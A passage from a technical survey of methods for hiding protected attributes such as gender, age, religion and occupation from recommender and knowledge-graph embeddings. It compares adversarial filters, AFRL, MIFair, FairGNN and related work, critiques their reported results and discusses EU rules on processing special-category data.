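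The explanation about averaging is also open to question. Fisher and colleagues say that each filter learns to remove only one attribute, but under the published loss the filters learn to hide attributes in combination. The example commands in the code include a setting for drawing random requests, and Fisher and colleagues don't say whether they used it. Without it, the filters might never have been trained together. Fisher and colleagues also note that the code reports hiding results for one filter at a time, which would not reveal a leak caused by averaging.

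The rerun is therefore weak evidence against averaging itself, but stronger evidence that the filters work poorly on Freebase. Bose and Hamilton had found the same weakness on Freebase with different attributes and a different embedding method.

### A filter for every request

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, compared averaging with training a separate filter for every combination of attributes a user might ask to hide. With three attributes, this requires seven filters, while averaging requires three. All the filters share one recommender, so training a filter for each combination still takes less work than training a new embedding for each.

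They tested both approaches on MovieLens-1M and on a small set of insurance purchases, with four recommenders and three attributes. Separate filters left a lower probe AUC in 17 of the 24 comparisons, including all 12 with the two simplest recommenders but only 5 of the 12 with the two based on neural networks. On MovieLens, both approaches lowered the AUC for gender from 0.70–0.79 to 0.50–0.61.

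The next table shows how much accuracy BiasedMF, one of the simple recommenders, lost on MovieLens with each request. Accuracy is measured by NDCG@5, which covers the top five recommendations.

| Attributes hidden | Separate filters | Averaged filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −3.7% | −6.3% |
| Age | −4.4% | −5.9% |
| Occupation | −4.3% | −5.8% |
| Gender and age | −5.0% | −4.6% |
| Gender and occupation | −5.3% | −4.4% |
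| Age and occupation | −5.8% | −4.4% |

With separate filters, hiding two attributes reduced performance more than hiding either one alone, as expected, but with averaged filters it reduced performance less. Li and colleagues argue that, as with Ana's religion filter, training the filters together forces the gender filter to remove some information about age too, which increases the loss from hiding a single attribute. A second filter may restore some harmless information that the first one removed, which would explain why the loss was smaller when two attributes were hidden.

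Separate filters become impractical as attributes are added, because each one is trained only when its exact combination of attributes is requested. With ten attributes, that happens in about one batch in 1,024, whereas an averaged filter is trained in about half of all batches, however many attributes there are. Even with three attributes, Li and colleagues found that separate filters usually needed more passes through the data. They recommend separate filters for short lists of attributes and averaged filters for long ones.

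### Adding back what the user allows

Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*, reverse the procedure. Their system, AFRL, first hides every attribute and then adds back the ones that the user hasn't asked to hide. It starts from a finished user embedding and trains three kinds of network:

1. A base network plays the adversarial game against one discriminator per attribute. It produces an embedding that hides all the attributes but otherwise stays as close as possible to the original.
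2. For each attribute, a small network extracts an embedding that should contain that attribute and nothing else.
3. A final network receives the base embedding, the embeddings of the permitted attributes, and zeros in place of the others. It combines them into one embedding for the recommender.

The second kind of network minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{z}_k \rVert^2 - \beta \log C_k(\mathbf{z}_k, a_k),$$

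where **z**ₖ is the extracted embedding and *C*ₖ is the probability that a helper classifier gives to the person's true value *a*ₖ. The first term penalises large numbers, which discourages the network from passing on anything unnecessary. The second rewards it for making the attribute easy to read, and β sets the balance between the two.

The system now takes the request as an input, so training it once covers every request. Ten attributes require one base network, ten attribute networks and one final network. The adversarial game is also simpler, because its objective is always to hide every attribute.

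The table compares AFRL with three other methods on MovieLens-1M when a user hides gender, age and occupation together. The recommender is SASRec, which predicts a user's next film from the order of the previous ones. PFRec uses adversarial training with instructions tailored to each combination of attributes. FFVAE is designed to encode the attributes in separate parts of the embedding, so that it can leave out the parts for attributes a user wants hidden.

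| Method | Average probe AUC | NDCG@10 | Change in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 0.688 | 0.571 | |
| Li and colleagues' separate filters | 0.623 | 0.475 | −17% |
| PFRec | 0.517 | 0.419 | −27% |
| FFVAE | 0.596 | 0.361 | −37% |
| AFRL | 0.546 | 0.549 | −4% |

AFRL lost by far the least accuracy, although PFRec hid the attributes better. But the comparison with separate filters may make AFRL look better than it is. With PMF, Li and colleagues reported a probe AUC of 0.54 for gender after filtering, while Zhu and colleagues got 0.65 from the same method on the same collection of ratings.

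AFRL did less well on a large set of advertisement clicks from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. When users hid only gender, the probe's AUC with SASRec fell from 0.708 to 0.594, so the probe kept almost half of its advantage over guessing.

On MovieLens with PMF, the average AUC was 0.53 when users hid gender, 0.52 when they hid age, and 0.52 when they hid all three attributes, but 0.72 when they hid gender and age. Zhu and colleagues don't comment on the 0.72. It may be a misprint, but it could also be a failure on that one combination, which is a reason to test every combination separately when there are few enough. Zhu and colleagues tested AFRL with only three attributes, so whether it works with ten or fifty is unknown.

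AFRL's way of adding attributes back also limits what it can hide. Zhu and colleagues keep all the information about a permitted attribute, including the part that overlaps with a hidden one, and they maintain that this doesn't reduce fairness. But suppose a user hides gender and leaves occupation visible. If 90% of the service's nurses are women, a probe can guess nurses' gender with 90% accuracy from an embedding that fully records occupation. Some users may accept this, since they chose to leave their occupation visible, but the embedding doesn't meet Bose and Hamilton's standard, which requires it to be independent of gender.

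*Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) extends the idea of training once and adjusting later: it proposes a recommender whose fairness the service can change after training.

### What a request can reveal

The requests in these experiments were random, but real users would choose their own. Bose and Hamilton warn that women might ask for fairness more often than men, which could create new inequalities. For example, if hiding gender lowers accuracy, the group that asks more often will get worse recommendations on average.

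Choosing to hide an attribute can also reveal it. Suppose a service has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 400 of the women and 100 of the men ask it to hide their gender. An outsider who can tell which embeddings were filtered could guess "woman" for all 500 and be right 80% of the time, even if the filter works perfectly. The service could check for this by training a probe to predict who made a request. Filtering everyone's gender would remove the clue, but people could no longer choose whether to have theirs hidden.

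### Hiding gender and age but revealing young women

Even when an embedding hides each attribute perfectly, it may still reveal a combination of them. Suppose a service has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and its embedding gives each person a single number:

| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | −1 |
| Men | −1 | 1 |

Half of the people at 1 are women, and so are half of those at −1, so no probe can predict gender better than chance, and the same is true of age. But the number rules out two of the four groups, so a guess at someone's exact group is right half the time instead of a quarter. Anyone who knows a user's age and number can work out their gender with certainty. If the service recommends a film to everyone at 1, it reaches half of each gender and half of each age group, which satisfies demographic parity for both attributes,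 but it reaches every younger woman and no older women.

In terms of mutual information, with *g* for gender and *b* for age band,

$$I(z;\, g, b) = I(z;\, g) + I(z;\, b \mid g) = 0 + 0.693.$$

The first term is the information the number gives about gender alone. The second is the information it gives about age to someone who already knows the person's gender. Bose and Hamilton's penalty covers only single attributes, and they acknowledge that hiding each one does not guarantee fairness for subgroups.

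The probes in all four studies above predicted one attribute at a time, so their results can't show whether combinations leaked. A stronger probe wouldn't help if it worked the same way. A simple way to check is to give the probe a person's age along with the embedding and train it to predict gender. With more attributes, the audit also has to cover larger combinations, because an embedding can hide every pair of three attributes and still reveal something about all three together.

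Pal (2026), in *A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs with Applications to Fair Graph Mining*, states a related theorem about graph neural networks. It says that adversarial training on single attributes can't enforce fairness for groups that combine three or more attributes, or for "exclusive-or" groups, whose membership depends on whether an odd number of conditions hold. The people at 1 in the table form an exclusive-or group, since each is either a woman or at least 35, but not both. Pal gives no proof with the theorem, and "can't enforce" is too strong, because giving everyone the same embedding hides every combination. "Can't guarantee" would be accurate, and the table shows that this is already true with two attributes.

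Pal writes the groups to protect as a logical rule and penalises the model whenever the average prediction for a group named in the rule differs from the average for everyone. In a test on Pokec-z, a social network, the rule combined gender, region and age. Pal reports smaller gaps between groups and higher accuracy than with earlier methods. But the earlier methods couldn't use the full rule, so Pal gave them simpler ones, and it is unsurprising that they did worse on the full one. Pal's method also protects only the groups that its users think to include in the rule.

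A more general remedy is to treat the combination as a single attribute and train one discriminator to predict it. An embedding that is independent of the combination is also independent of each attribute and every smaller combination. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which is the problem the filters were meant to avoid. On MovieLens-1M, two genders, seven age bands and 21 occupations make 294 groups for 6,040 users, or about 20 users per group on average. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups.

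*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) penalises dependence on the whole combination of attributes without using a discriminator. In each training batch, it estimates the mutual information between people's groups and the model's predictions, using the size of each group and the probabilities the model gives its members. The paper reports less bias with a modest loss of accuracy on census records and photographs of faces. The census test had only eight groups, from three attributes with two values each, and neither test involved a graph.

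Monnier and colleagues note that every batch must include enough people from every group for the estimate to be reliable. This was already difficult with the photographs, where one group of women was hundreds of times larger than another. With the 294 groups in MovieLens, a batch of 256 users couldn't include even one person from each.

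## Why is an attribute with many values harder to hide?

Religion, ethnicity, nationality and occupation can each have dozens of values, and combining attributes can produce hundreds of groups. Each extra value adds another group whose embeddings the encoder has to make similar to the rest, and most of these extra groups contain only a few people.

### Counting dimensions

Suppose each user's embedding is two numbers, (*x*, *y*), and a linear discriminator gives the user a score of *x* for "nurse", *y* for "engineer" and 0 for "teacher". To make the first two scores equal, the encoder has to put every user on the line *x* = *y*. To make all three equal, it has to set *x* = *y* = 0, which puts everyone at the same point. In general, equal scores for *k* values require *k* − 1 equations, and each equation can remove one dimension from the embedding.

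GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) groups users into two genders, seven age bands and 21 occupations, one of which is "other" or not specified. Hiding all three attributes takes up to 1 + 6 + 20 = 27 equations. Bose and Hamilton gave each user 30 numbers, so as few as three dimensions might remain. Each film would still have 30 numbers, but if users differ in only three dimensions, the rest of a film's numbers can only raise or lower its score equally for all users. The system could still learn which films are popular, but it would have only three numbers to describe each user's taste.

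Matching the average embeddings of all 294 combinations of gender, age and occupation would take up to 293 equations, but the embedding has only 30 dimensions. Some combinations may have no users, but 31 groups are enough to use up every dimension. With about 20 users per group, the averages would also differ by chance in every direction, so forcing them to match exactly could delete everything in the embedding even if it held no information about the groups.

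*LEACE* (2023) proves the corresponding result for averages: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every value of the attribute has the same average embedding. Its exact linear erasure method removed 17 of the 768 dimensions in embeddings from BERT, a language model, to hide 18 parts of speech. That was a loss of about 2%, whereas removing 20 of 30 dimensions to hide occupation would be a loss of two thirds.

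These counts are worst cases. If the averages of the seven age bands lie on a straight line, removing that one direction equalises all seven. An encoder can also rearrange people so that the averages match without losing any dimensions, as in the earlier example with women at two opposite corners of a square and men at the other two. That example also shows why the counts apply only to linear information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear classifiers may still recover an attribute when the groups' averages are equal.

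### Rare values and weak signals

Occupations in MovieLens vary greatly in size. They average 288 users each, but *Robust Reputation Independence in Ranking Systems for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (2022) gives a standard deviation of 223. The data include 759 college and graduate students but only 17 farmers, so about half of all random batches of 256 users would contain no farmers. Until the discriminator learns to recognise farmers, it can't give the encoder a useful direction for moving their embeddings.

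Learning to recognise a rare value also barely lowers the discriminator's loss. A discriminator that predicts only from how common each occupation is has an average loss of 2.77. If the embedding revealed every farmer with certainty and nothing about anyone else, the best possible loss would be 2.75. Giving rare values more weight would help, but each farmer would need about 45 times a student's weight for the two occupations to count equally, and the discriminator could then do well by memorising the 17 farmers.

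Accuracy is just as insensitive and would hardly change even if every farmer were exposed. In the same example, a probe that correctly identified all the farmers and predicted "student" for everyone else would be right for 12.8% of users, compared with 12.6% if it always predicted "student".

This makes Bose and Hamilton's result for occupation hard to interpret. Their probe scored 0.146 on the unprotected embedding, against a majority baseline of 0.126. With about 600 test users, that difference is 12 people, and chance can move an accuracy of this size by nearly three points. Because the probe found almost nothing before adversarial training, its score of 0.121 afterward is little evidence of whether the training worked.

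The other scores also suggest that these differences are not meaningful. Accuracy at predicting occupation was 0.131 after training to hide occupation but 0.108 after training to hide age, so training to hide age appeared to hide occupation better. The ratings probably do contain information about occupation, because the 2026 attack on recommendation lists identified it for up to 21.4% of users in the same collection.

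Balanced accuracy is a better measure than F1 when an attribute has only a few values. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) used a neural probe to predict which of three age bands a user belonged to. The probe scored 0.717 on F1 and 0.606 on balanced accuracy before removal, and 0.566 and 0.333 after one version of the paper's method. Guessing among three values gives a balanced accuracy of 0.333, so the F1 score of 0.566 is presumably the share of users in the largest band. Comparing that F1 score with one third would suggest a large leak, although the probe had found none.

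With 21 occupations, however, balanced accuracy depends heavily on a few people, because each occupation counts equally in the average, however few users it has. A test on 600 users would include about two farmers, and recognising one of them would raise the score by 2.4 points, half of the 4.8% expected from guessing. A separate AUC for each occupation, with a margin of error, would at least show which occupations have too little data to support a conclusion.

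Some studies avoid the problem by merging values. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) divides MovieLens occupations into working and non-working, and ages into three bands, which leaves 12 combined groups for 620 test users. Merging makes the measurements more reliable and reduces the equations for occupation from 20 to one. But an embedding could then pass the test while clearly distinguishing farmers from lawyers, since both count as working.

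### Using the embedding's own scores as the discriminator

Fisher and colleagues designed their 2020 method for knowledge graphs, where attributes such as religion are relations with many possible values. It needs no separate discriminator, because an embedding that can score "this person's religion is Catholicism" can already guess religion. Training works as follows:

1. Train the embedding on all the facts, including those that state people's gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality. This teaches the vectors for "religion" and "Catholicism" to identify Catholics as well as they can.
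2. For each person in the batch, calculate the score of each of the 30 commonest religions, and do the same for ethnicity and nationality. For gender, use the two commonest values.
3. Convert each set of scores into probabilities and penalise their distance from a uniform distribution.
4. Hold the vectors for relations and values fixed while reducing this penalty, so that only the people's embeddings move.

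If **p** is the person's embedding, **r** the relation and **v**ₘ the *m*th of *M* values, the penalty for one attribute is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{M} \log \frac{1/M}{q_m}, \qquad q_m = \frac{e^{(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r})\cdot\mathbf{v}_m}}{\sum_n e^{(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r})\cdot\mathbf{v}_n}} .$$

The penalty is zero when all the probabilities are equal. Training averages the penalty over people and attributes, multiplies it by a removal weight, and adds it to the ordinary link loss. The target probabilities don't have to be equal. For example, Fisher and colleagues suggest grouping religions if the main aim is to hide whether someone is a believer.

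The dot product is linear, so the earlier count applies. Giving two genders equal scores takes one equation, and giving 30 values equal scores takes 29. Hiding all four attributes therefore takes up to 1 + 3 × 29 = 88 equations for each person. Fisher and colleagues make the same point geometrically. A person's embedding only has to lie midway between two genders, but they consider it implausible that it could be equally distant from every religion. An exact solution can exist if the embedding has enough dimensions, but it leaves fewer dimensions for everything else.

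The penalty is also weaker when there are many values. Suppose a person's true value is twice as probable as each alternative. With two values, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the penalty is 0.059. With 30 values, the true value has a probability of 2/31 and the penalty is 0.010, although picking the highest score still identifies the true value every time. The push on the true value's score also falls, from 0.167 to 0.031. This is one reason to expect that attributes with more values need a larger weight.

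Hiding an attribute from every prediction also blocks some uses that few people would object to, such as predicting which languages someone speaks from their nationality. Fisher and colleagues therefore learn an "attribute vector" for each value and add it to the person's embedding only for approved predictions. For example, the vector for a person's religion can be used to predict whether she is a nun, but not whether she is a banker. They approved 60 relations and 128 professions by hand for Freebase.

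To train these vectors, they copy each fact about a person's attribute, replace the relation in the copy with a twin relation, and add the attribute vector to the person's embedding. The vector for "Catholicism" is therefore trained to help predict that a person is Catholic. They discard the twin relations after training because there is no use in predicting someone's religion from a vector that already includes it.

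### Results on three knowledge graphs

On a Freebase sample of about 15,000 entities, a weight of 1 was enough to reduce a neural probe to the majority baseline for gender. For religion, ethnicity and nationality, the probe came close to the baseline only at weights of 50 or more, and Fisher and colleagues chose 100. These weights left too much information on a sample of 3 million entities, so Fisher and colleagues raised them to 100 for gender and 500 for the other attributes. They didn't retune the weights for Wikidata, which has 20 million entities, because of the computation required.

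The table shows the probe's accuracy before and after debiasing, with the majority baseline in brackets.

| Attribute | Small Freebase | Larger Freebase | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.990 → 0.767 (0.767) | 0.990 → 0.788 (0.778) | 0.998 → 0.979 (0.777) |
| Religion | 0.552 → 0.291 (0.292) | 0.756 → 0.306 (0.256) | 0.843 → 0.694 (0.381) |
| Ethnicity | 0.534 → 0.166 (0.142) | 0.686 → 0.431 (0.227) | 0.805 → 0.738 (0.269) |
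| Nationality | 0.799 → 0.594 (0.594) | 0.844 → 0.435 (0.380) | 0.749 → 0.644 (0.239) |

The method worked well on the small graph, where only ethnicity stayed slightly above the baseline. On the larger Freebase sample, the probe kept 44% of its original advantage for ethnicity, compared with 5% for gender and 10 to 12% for religion and nationality. On Wikidata, the probe still identified gender for 97.9% of people.

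The number of values can't explain all of this, because gender has two commonly used values in each graph. With a weight of 1, the probe's accuracy on gender was 0.767 on the small Freebase sample but 0.979 on the larger one. Something about the larger graphs evidently makes every attribute harder to hide. Shorter training may also have contributed on Wikidata, where the embedding had 10 passes through the data instead of 50.

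A larger weight didn't always help, either. On the larger Freebase sample, the probe's accuracy on ethnicity was 0.334 with the original weights and 0.431 with the higher ones. Yet the embedding's own scores suggested that the higher weights hid ethnicity better, since the gap in score between a person's true ethnicity and the alternatives fell from 2.72 to 1.87. Information may have moved to a form that the dot product misses and a neural probe can find, a risk Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Random variation between training runs could also be responsible.

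Link prediction got only slightly worse, as the mean reciprocal ranks in the next table show. The test excludes facts that directly state one of the four attributes, about 2% of the total, because the method is designed not to predict them.

| Graph | Ordinary | With the penalty | With attribute vectors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Freebase | 0.680 | 0.671 | 0.679 |
| Larger Freebase | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.684 |
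| Wikidata | 0.493 | 0.485 | 0.495 |

Fisher and colleagues reran Bose and Hamilton's filters on the small graph, where the filters scored only 0.426. For each approved relation, they also calculated how much the attribute vectors changed the mean reciprocal rank. The median improvement was about 25% on small Freebase, 6% on the larger sample and 12% on Wikidata.

We can't conclude from the Wikidata figures that hiding an attribute does little harm to performance, because so little was hidden there. The two Freebase samples are better evidence, but their averages also include facts about films, places and other things that the penalty doesn't apply to. Performance on facts about people could drop more than the averages do.

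### The cost of choosing the weights

Each new weight requires training another embedding. On the small Freebase sample, 50 passes with attribute vectors took about 75 minutes. On Wikidata, 10 passes took about 10 hours on a machine with 64 processors. Fisher and colleagues compared weights of 1, 10, 50 and 100. Trying every combination of these weights for four attributes would take 256 runs, or more than 100 days on Wikidata.

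They avoided this by picking the best weight for each attribute from a single series of tests. That works only if the attributes don't affect each other much, and nationality, ethnicity and religion are clearly related. Tuning the weights on a small graph and reusing them on a large one would take even less computation, but their results show that this can fail badly.

### People outside the 30 commonest values

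The penalty compares only the 30 most common values of an attribute. Suppose a graph has two common religions and one rare one, represented by (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the penalty covers only the common ones. It makes the first two entries of each person's embedding equal but doesn't limit the third. Followers of the rare religion could then all have the embedding (0, 0, 1) and everyone else (0, 0, 0). The penalty would be zero, but anyone with the embeddings could identify every follower of the rare religion.

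Real values are rarely this separate, so equalising the common religions may partly hide a rare one too. But the penalty doesn't guarantee this, and exposure can be particularly harmful for members of a small minority. Raising the limit from 30 to 300 would cover more people but require up to 270 more equations. Putting all the rare values into one "other" category would add only one equation, but followers of two rare religions could still have clearly different embeddings.

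### Treating age as a number

Age has an order that religion lacks, so a discriminator can predict it as a single number instead of choosing a band. *LEACE* extends its result to such attributes by showing that a least-squares prediction can't beat a constant guess if every entry of the embedding has zero covariance with age. This condition takes one equation instead of six.

*Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) trains one discriminator to predict age by minimising squared error and another to predict gender. On MovieLens, hiding age alone raised a fresh probe's typical error in predicting age from 8.7 to 10.3 years. That is no better than guessing the median age of 25 for everyone, which gives an error of about 10.0 years. The recommendations' NDCG fell by only 0.3%. Among the runs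 that hid both attributes, the one that hid age best lowered NDCG by 2.7%, and gender was still detectable with a balanced accuracy of 0.59.

MovieLens is a poor test of hiding exact ages, though. GroupLens records only an age band for each user, coded by a number such as 25 for ages 25 to 34, and codes everyone under 18 as 1. The average age of 30.6 that Escobedo and colleagues report matches these codes, so their discriminator was apparently trained to predict an age of 1 for a 17-year-old. On their Last.fm data, the probe's error barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.3 years. They suggest that age is less closely related to musical taste in that data.

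Defeating a discriminator trained with squared error also doesn't guarantee that age is completely hidden. Suppose everyone at position 1 is 40 years old, while half of the people at −1 are 20 and the other half are 60. The best prediction is 40 at both positions, so position doesn't help the discriminator, even though position 1 reveals a person's exact age. A discriminator that chose among three age bands would detect this leak.

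Tuning still takes a lot of computation when age is treated as a number. Escobedo and colleagues tried six weights for each of their two attributes, testing all 36 combinations. The same search over four attributes would require 1,296 combinations.

### How many values recent studies use

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 allow for many values in principle, but their tests use attributes with only a few. Monnier and colleagues present MIFair as suitable for complex groups, yet their census test reduces race to white and non-white, and relationship status to in or not in a family. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* assumes an attribute with two values throughout. Yu and colleagues note that an earlier method for removing attributes after training also handled only two values at first, and that later work extended it to more.

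*A Deep Latent Factor Graph Clustering with Fairness-Utility Trade-off Perspective* (Ghodsi, Seyedi and colleagues, 2025) studies the related problem of dividing a graph into clusters that each contain the same mix of groups as the whole population. Its method uses *m* − 1 constraints per cluster for *m* groups, since the last group's share follows from the others. The paper tests the method on eleven networks, where the attribute with the most values is country on LastFM, with six.

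Klein and Nabi's 2025 test used 100 classes, which is much closer to the number of values for occupation or nationality, but its data were photographs of objects. In a graph, few people would share each rare value, and those people would also have few links. An image test with equally common classes can't show how well a method would protect them.

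## Can it work when most people's attributes are unknown?

The discriminator can't learn from people whose attribute is missing, and in the basic adversarial setup the encoder gets no penalty for them either. Roy and Boddeti's uniform target lets the encoder train on everyone, but the discriminator still needs people with known attributes. If each person's embedding is its own set of parameters, training might hide gender only for the few who disclosed it.

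Many services have few records of their users' protected attributes. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) cites a survey in which only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public. For some attributes, the law also restricts what a service may record.

### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats gender and age as ordinary personal data. Article 9 sets stricter rules for "special categories", which include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. Companies may process these only if an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but that covers only the people who agree. Another, Article 9(2)(g), applies when a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

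The EU's AI Act originally gave such permission only to providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. A company may now process special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

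1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company puts technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised staff bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
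6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have worked.

Outside high-risk systems, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A job site could argue this more easily than a film service. The article is about bias, not privacy, so it gives no clear basis for collecting people's religion just to keep it out of an embedding.

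The deletion rule is awkward for adversarial training because a recommender is retrained as new ratings arrive, and each new version needs a discriminator and then a fresh probe. If the company deletes the labels after correcting the first version, it can't check the second. On a plain reading, the fourth condition also stops the company from giving the labels to an outside auditor.

Article 4a doesn't oblige anyone to disclose an attribute, and it creates no duty to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. The main duties for high-risk uses on the AI Act's list start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The GDPR may also change. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on simplifying it, but negotiations with the Parliament are still to come.

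### Estimating the missing attributes

Dai and Wang's system, FairGNN, fills in the missing attributes by guessing. Its task is to classify nodes, for example by predicting a social network user's field of work from the user's profile and friendships. It trains in four steps:

1. Train an estimator, a small graph neural network, on the people whose attribute is known. Homophily makes this possible.
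2. Use the estimator to give everyone else a probability for each value of the attribute.
3. Train a discriminator to predict the known and estimated attributes from embeddings that a separate graph neural network, the classifier, produces.
4. Train the classifier to predict the field of work while making the discriminator fail, then return to the second step.

The estimator and the classifier have to be separate networks because the estimator needs to encode the attribute and the classifier should not. The combined loss is

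$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{est}} + \alpha\,\big|\text{Cov}(\hat{s}, \hat{y})\big| - \beta\, L_{\text{disc}},$$

where *L*_class, *L*_est and *L*_disc are the three networks' own losses, *ŝ* is the known or estimated attribute, *ŷ* is the classifier's prediction, and β is the removal weight. (As published, this objective also adjusts the estimator, which could then lower the total by making its guesses vaguer. Holding the estimates fixed in the fourth step would prevent that.)

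Dai and Wang added the covariance term because adversarial training is unstable. If a site shows a job to 30% of the people it guesses are men and 10% of those it guesses are women, and the two groups are equally large, the covariance is ¼ × 0.2 = 0.05. It is zero when the groups' average predictions are equal. This penalty doesn't require training a second network against the classifier, so it can't cause the cycling described earlier. But equal averages are a weak condition, because a cut-off can still select half of one group and none of the other, as in the earlier film example.

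### When wrong estimates do no harm

Dai and Wang prove that hiding the estimated attribute also hides the true one if the estimator does better than random guessing and its errors are unrelated to the embedding among people with the same true attribute.

The proof is short. Let *W* and *M* be the distributions of women's and men's embeddings. Among people the estimator labels as women, a share *p* really are women, and among those it labels as men, a share *q* are women. If the errors are unrelated to the embedding, the two labelled groups have the distributions *pW* + (1 − *p*)*M* and *qW* + (1 − *q*)*M*, and the difference between them is

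$$(p - q)\,(W - M).$$

A successful game makes this difference zero. Since *p* and *q* differ whenever the estimator is informative, *W* must equal *M*.

Suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the estimator mislabels a random 20% of each. Then *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so every measured difference between women and men shrinks to 60% of its true size. If 900 women and 100 men have an embedding of 1 and everyone else has −1, a probe with the true labels is right 90% of the time. With the estimated labels, 740 supposed women and 260 supposed men are at 1, so a discriminator is right 74% of the time. The leakage appears to be 0.120 instead of 0.368, but the discriminator still pushes the encoder in the right direction. Detecting a weak leak takes nearly three times as many people (1/0.6² ≈ 2.8) as with correct labels.

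Errors related to the embedding can hide a leak completely. In the next example, the estimator again misclassifies 200 women and 200 men, but the embedding has three positions.

| Position | Women labelled as women | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

At every position, half of the people carry the label "woman", so the discriminator can do no better than chance and its loss does not push the encoder to change anything. Yet everyone at 1 is a woman and everyone at −1 is a man. A probe with the true labels would classify those 800 people with certainty and be right for 70% of people overall, which is the worst possible result for this error rate. The covariance penalty does not detect the leak either. If the classifier accepts only the people at 1, it accepts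 20% of each labelled group but 40% of the women and none of the men.

Dai and Wang argue that the errors should be unrelated to the embedding because the estimator and the classifier share no parameters. But both networks take the same profiles and links as input. The estimator is more likely to label a woman as a man if most of her friends are men, and those friendships also shape her embedding. The second condition therefore probably fails to some extent in any graph with homophily, and only a test with true attributes can show how much this matters.

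### Results with 200 known attributes

Dai and Wang ran such tests on two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and on a small graph of NBA basketball players who follow one another on Twitter. For Pokec, they hid which of two regions a user lived in while predicting the user's field of work. For the NBA, they hid whether a player was American while predicting whether the player earned more than the median salary. They used the true attributes to calculate the parity gap between the two groups. Both versions in the table use a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

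| Graph | Known attributes in training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FairGNN | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 200 of 67,797 | 70.4% | 70.1% | 9.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Pokec-n | 200 of 66,569 | 70.3% | 70.0% | 9.4 points | 0.6 points |
| NBA | 50 of 403 | 71.9% | 71.5% | 10.2 points | 0.7 points |

FairGNN nearly closed the gap when it knew the regions of only 0.3% of Pokec users, so any errors by the estimator did little harm here. Bose and Hamilton's method, given the regions of the same 200 users on Pokec-z, left a gap of 3.1 points. Its accuracy was only 65.9%, but debiasing is not the only reason, because the method doesn't use people's profiles.

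Dai and Wang then varied the number of Pokec-z users whose region was known from 3,000 down to 200. The parity gap stayed about the same with the estimator, but without it the gap was large when few regions were known. A weaker estimator that ignored the links had an AUC of 0.69 instead of 0.80, but the parity gap was only slightly larger, which is consistent with the theorem.

Region is a favourable choice of attribute, though, because 95% of the friendships in Pokec-z join people from the same region. An attribute with less homophily would be harder to estimate, although hiding it would also reduce link prediction accuracy less.

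None of these tests involved link prediction. FairGNN has to equalise one yes-or-no prediction per person, and the covariance penalty acts on that prediction directly. A recommender makes a separate prediction for every film and would need a separate penalty for each. Dai and Wang also didn't probe the embeddings, which may still have revealed region even though the small gaps show that the predictions were nearly equal between regions.

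A service that had the attributes of only 200 users couldn't have checked the result either. Dai and Wang had the true regions of many more users for validation and testing. In a sample of 200 Pokec-z users, about 130 would come from the larger region and 70 from the smaller one, and chance alone could move the measured gap by about 14 points either way, which is more than the whole gap in the ordinary network.

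### What newer methods need

*FairGU* (Luo, Qing et al., 2026) uses FairGNN's estimator, discriminator and covariance penalty in a system that removes users' influence from a trained model at their request. Its results suggest that the quality of the estimates matters more than Dai and Wang found. Training the estimator alongside the other networks instead of beforehand raised the parity gap from 0.7 to 3.9 points on Pokec-n and from 0.4 to 4.2 points on a graph of people's incomes.

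*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes Fair-ICD, which needs more attribute labels because both of its steps require people's attributes. It replaces neighbours from a person's own group with similar people from the other group, then trains a discriminator. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of neighbours from the other region from 0.7 to 8.1 and cut the parity gap from 3.8 to 0.7 points.

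*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains without known or estimated attributes. It first trains a model on the examples the model is already most confident about, which exaggerates its biases. It then trains a new model that gives extra weight to the people the first one misclassified, especially those for whom a small change in the profile would greatly change the error. The method assumes that a biased model makes such errors more often in the group it serves badly.

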